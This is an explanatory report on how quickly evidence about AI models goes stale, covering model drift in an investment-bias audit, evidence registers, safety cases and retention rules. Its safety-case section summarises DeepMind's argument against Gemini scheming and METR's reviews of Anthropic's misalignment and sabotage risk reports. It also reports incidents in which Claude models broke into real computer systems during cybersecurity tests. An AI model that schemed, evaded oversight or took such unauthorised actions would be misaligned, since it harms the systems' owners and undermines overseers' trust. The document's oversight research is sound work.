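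In a third run, five weeks after the second, GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, so its answers seem steady from month to month. Over the same five weeks, the premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both larger changes than GPT-4.1's over a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium had varied almost as much within a single run, so its drop may be noise, and one repeat per model is not enough to tell.

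The size and direction of a change can also depend on the measure. Claude's premium rose by a quarter in standard deviations but nearly doubled in euros, from about 36,700 to 71,100, because its amounts also became more variable. In DeepSeek's newer model, the preference shifted from how much it invested to whether it invested. Among founders who got money, the gap between elite and other universities fell from 30,400 euros to 9,400, but the gap in how often the model invested at all grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

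### When a bias outlasts the evidence for it

Models from five developers favoured elite founders in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In October 2026, six models each judged six different pitches, and the preference appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Facchini explains these results with a theory called evidence anchoring. A bias may belong to one model or to a whole class of models, perhaps because developers train them on similar text. The organisation responsible for a system may control the model or rent it from a provider. If an investment fund rents a model with a class-wide bias, the bias carries over to each new model, but the fund's evidence describes an old one, which the provider can alter or retire without asking the fund.

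The theory came after the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can't count as a test of it. The premium on the original pitch also ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, so the results are much better evidence for the direction of the effect across the class than for its size. A fund that tested many models could expect its next one to favour elite universities, but couldn't predict by how much. That would justify a precaution such as removing the university from the profile, but it wouldn't show that a particular model stays under a legal limit.

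Providers give little warning of changes. Facchini read the public policies of the five developers and the platform that hosted DeepSeek, and found that notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model whose usual period was six, though OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. No contract promised that a model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but a program that used the old name would not have detected it from the model's answers. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms.

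### Which findings need refreshing?

Published tests of language models can also be out of date by the time they appear. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication, with medians of 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a public successor. Only seven studies identified a model's exact version, and only three clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand and coded them alone, so these figures don't describe AI research in general.

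A finding about a specific model and date, such as "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024", remains true after newer models appear, but a general claim such as "language models score 68%" soon goes out of date. Iacono therefore argues that researchers should update individual claims instead of whole papers. Suppose a study of medical chatbots reports their accuracy, how often they refuse to answer, and how much patients trust them. A new model could immediately change the accuracy and a new filter could change the refusals, while the finding about trust might last for years.

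For claims that are both important and likely to change, the proposal is to choose a small set of cases in advance, rerun them on the successor model, and publish the result as a dated addition without changing the original analysis. A small set will catch only big changes. At an accuracy of about 68%, a 50-question test has a margin of error of plus or minus 13 percentage points. It is still unclear whether such samples predict the result of a full rerun.

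Many published results lack the details needed to rerun them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Its format has a field for marking a model or benchmark as superseded, but the field stays empty unless a developer volunteers the information.

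### What should end an approval?

An expiry date is easy to apply, but a model can change five weeks after an audit or hardly at all in a year. Several proposals therefore tie validity to the system's configuration as well as to the calendar. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, describes a register in which each piece of evidence has a date, an owner, a review date, an optional expiry date and a list of triggers for reassessment. The entry also lists the configuration that the testers used, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards, and how strongly the evidence depends on each part. When a part changes, a default table gives the response:

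| How strongly the evidence depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone reruns the test, although it can support an existing approval up to a deadline. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim goes back to "unresolved", and whoever approved the system must reconsider the approval. An approval can't expire later than the evidence it depends on. If an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest, and Srivastava treats the blank list as a defect in the entry. This rule is more lenient than the table's rules for critical parts, which require a review after a patch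 and make the evidence invalid after a major change.

Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the register improves decisions. The table treats each patch separately, so 20 patches in a row would never lead to a retest unless the operator limits the total. A harder problem is that someone must judge the size of a change before knowing its effect. In July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with a new safety filter and the same weights. An operator might class that as a patch, but a filter can change which requests the model refuses.

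Aviation has a rule based on the effect of a change instead of its size. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes this rule in DO-330, a standard for qualifying (approving) the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft software. A tool's qualification carries over if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment stay the same. If only the environment changes, the qualification lapses unless the company shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the company must qualify it again, using an impact analysis to determine which earlier results still count.

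The burden of proof therefore falls on the company that wants to keep its approval. This rule is harder to apply to a language model. An engineer can often trace which outputs of a conventional program a change could affect, but nobody can do this reliably for a neural network, so the only convincing way to show that a change is harmless is usually to rerun the tests. Zietsman suggests the rule for the written instructions that govern an AI system, which are easier to inspect, and promotes a commercial-style framework for checking them. US medical device regulators offer another way to limit the work by letting a manufacturer define in advance which changes it may make to an AI product and what performance it must maintain.

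*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the audit schedule to how fast each part of an AI company changes. Auditors would review slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor fast-changing areas, such as the model's behaviour and settings. Each certificate would list the assumptions behind it, and its status would drop automatically if one of them failed. The proposal doesn't settle how big a change in a model's capabilities should require a new certificate, because experts disagree.

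Continuous monitoring would help catch changes that a provider doesn't announce, but it needs large samples. Facchini calculates that two runs of 5,400 calls can detect a change of 0.10 in GPT-4.1's elite premium four times out of five. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so runs a quarter as large would detect only changes of about 0.20 as often, and could easily have missed the change in GPT-4.1.

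### How long does a safety case hold?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. It consists of a precise claim, evidence, and reasoning that links the two. Developers may still use it long after release. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) gives the example of a team that discovers a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. The team may consult the safety case from the model's release to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. If the developer has changed the model since then, the team could draw the wrong conclusion from a safety case that was sound when it was written.

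In older industries such as nuclear power, engineers maintain a safety case from early development until they shut the system down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. A dynamic safety case would link each claim to the measurements or events that could undermine it, and the developer would revise the argument when one occurred.

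*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines how long a real safety case could stay valid. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to DeepMind, the model would need both great skill at stealth and awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests indicated that it did not have both. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level.

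The external reviewers objected that the safety case depends on the model lacking some abilities that DeepMind is working to improve, because situational awareness makes a product more useful. They asked for the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

DeepMind's assumption holds only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the progress between tests. Suppose the critical level is 80 points on some test, the alert threshold is 65, and the current model scores 64. If new models gain 3 points a month, they will reach the critical level in a little over five months. Testing every three months would be safe, but testing every six would not. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, even three months is too long. This calculation also assumes steady progress, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities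 might change suddenly as models get larger.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers, who work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason gets weaker with every more capable model, whereas a conclusion based on strong safeguards could stay valid as long as they still worked against the new model.

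METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. But it also said the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, so the case for low risk may already have been weakening. METR's two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the last date Anthropic's report covered, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1.

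Stating the period an assessment covers avoids some confusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of four AI companies, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic has tried to make an assessment last longer by extending it to later models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. As with the plans for medical devices, this saves work if the developer sets narrow limits and checks each new model against them.

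### Current rules on renewal and retention

New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Facchini points out that the rule applies to a type of tool, while the audit measures one model on one date. If the provider changes the model a week later, the audit may still count as evidence for months.

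The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies more on events to trigger reassessment. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring, must monitor it throughout its life (Article 72) and repeat the formal assessment after a "substantial modification" (Article 43). The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18), but has to keep the system's logs only for a suitable period of at least six months (Article 19). Facchini finds no rule in the Act about how much notice the developer of an underlying general-purpose model must give before changing the model.

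The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and combines both approaches. A developer that signs the safety chapter must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, which is close to what DeepMind's reviewers wanted. It must update its report on the model when something seriously undermines those reasons, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The code's transparency chapter also requires developers to keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's release.

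Developers can change their rules between assessments. Anthropic, for example, revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August 2026 reports. To tell whether the models became more dangerous, a reader therefore needs both the old and the new thresholds.

Keeping transcripts for a long time also lets a company correct an investigation. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling files for METR in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The EU's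 retention rules for logs were not written for internal tests like these, but a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the January evidence before August.

Keeping evidence is of limited use to outsiders who can't see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Another reviewer could use that table to ask for the right files, but could not repeat the assessment from the public version.

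### The cost of short validity

Short validity periods limit how long people can rely on an outdated result, even when a provider changes a model without saying so. How much work it takes to renew a result depends largely on the kind of evidence. One of the October runs in the investment audit made 5,400 calls to Claude in about an hour, so an operator could repeat it every week. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months. If an approval based on such a review lasted three months from the date of the evidence, it would expire around the time the review came out.

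Evidence that a failure is rare is expensive in a different way. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Srivastava uses this formula to show that it takes 299 clean trials to bound the rate below 1% and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. A change that invalidates the earlier trials resets the count to zero. If each trial is a long task for an AI agent and the provider updates the model every month, the testers might never finish.

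Frequent renewal can also become routine. The more often a team has to renew a safety case, the more tempted it is to change the date without updating the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made.

If auditors improve the test each time, the results become harder to compare. The investment audit could compare 2025 with 2026 because the program had saved the exact prompts. But the program had not saved the name of the model that answered in 2025, which is one reason the cause of GPT-4.1's change remains unknown. Auditors can keep a fixed core of questions and add new ones, although developers may eventually train on the fixed core, by accident or on purpose.

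A sensible compromise is to repeat automated tests often and let safety cases, which take more work, expire when a listed assumption fails, or after a year in case nobody notices the failure. Aviation's default seems right for decisions that could do serious harm: a change suspends the approval until someone shows that the evidence still applies. This would be wasteful for a tool that sorts newsletters.

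### A record that keeps its history

Renewing a record should not erase the old version. When METR (2026) revised its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published the original and updated reviews with a list of the differences. An append-only record keeps every old entry, because people can add entries but can't change or delete them.

Suppose a city uses a language model to screen applications for business grants. The city allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the approval rates of two groups of applicants, and an auditor must show with 95% confidence that the true gap is within this limit. Each test uses 2,000 matched applications per group, and the model approves about half of them, so the margin of error for a one-sided test is 2.6 points.

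On 20 January, an official approves the system based on the auditor's first test. On 3 April, the provider adds a new filter, but the city doesn't learn of it until 20 April. In June, the auditor discovers that the January test program had wrongly counted some rejections as approvals.

| Entry | Recorded | Configuration | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January | Old filter | Gap of 2 points, at most 4.6 | Supported, review due 12 July |
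| 2 | 20 April | New filter, in use since 3 April | No test yet | Retest due 11 May; replaces entry 1 for current use |
| 3 | 8 May | New filter | Gap of 9 points, at least 6.4 | Refuted, approval suspended; replaces entry 2 |
| 4 | 2 June | Old filter | Corrected January gap of 4 points, at most 6.6 | Unresolved; replaces entry 1 |

The entries include both kinds of failure. The new filter is a change in the world, and the mistake in the test program is a loss of support. The city needs to review decisions from 3 April to 8 May because the model was treating the groups too differently. It also needs to review those from 20 January to 2 April, for the weaker reason that the January test no longer shows that the true gap was within the limit, although it may have been.

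In July, an investigator asks whether the official should have approved the system. Only entry 1 existed on 20 January, and it met the city's rule, so the approval was reasonable even though the evidence later proved faulty. The city also could not have known about the new filter before 20 April. From then until 8 May, the city knew its test was out of date but kept using the model, and the investigator can ask whether it should have paused.

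If the auditor had simply corrected the January entry in June, the investigator would have found an approval next to a test result of "at most 6.6" and a limit of 5. The official would have appeared to have ignored the rules.

Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, which makes such changes detectable. Anyone who altered entry 1 would then have to recalculate every later hash, and an outside body that held a copy of the latest hash would notice. This protects the entries from later tampering but does not make them accurate. The applications contain personal data that the city may have to delete, so it should store them separately and keep only their hashes in the permanent record.
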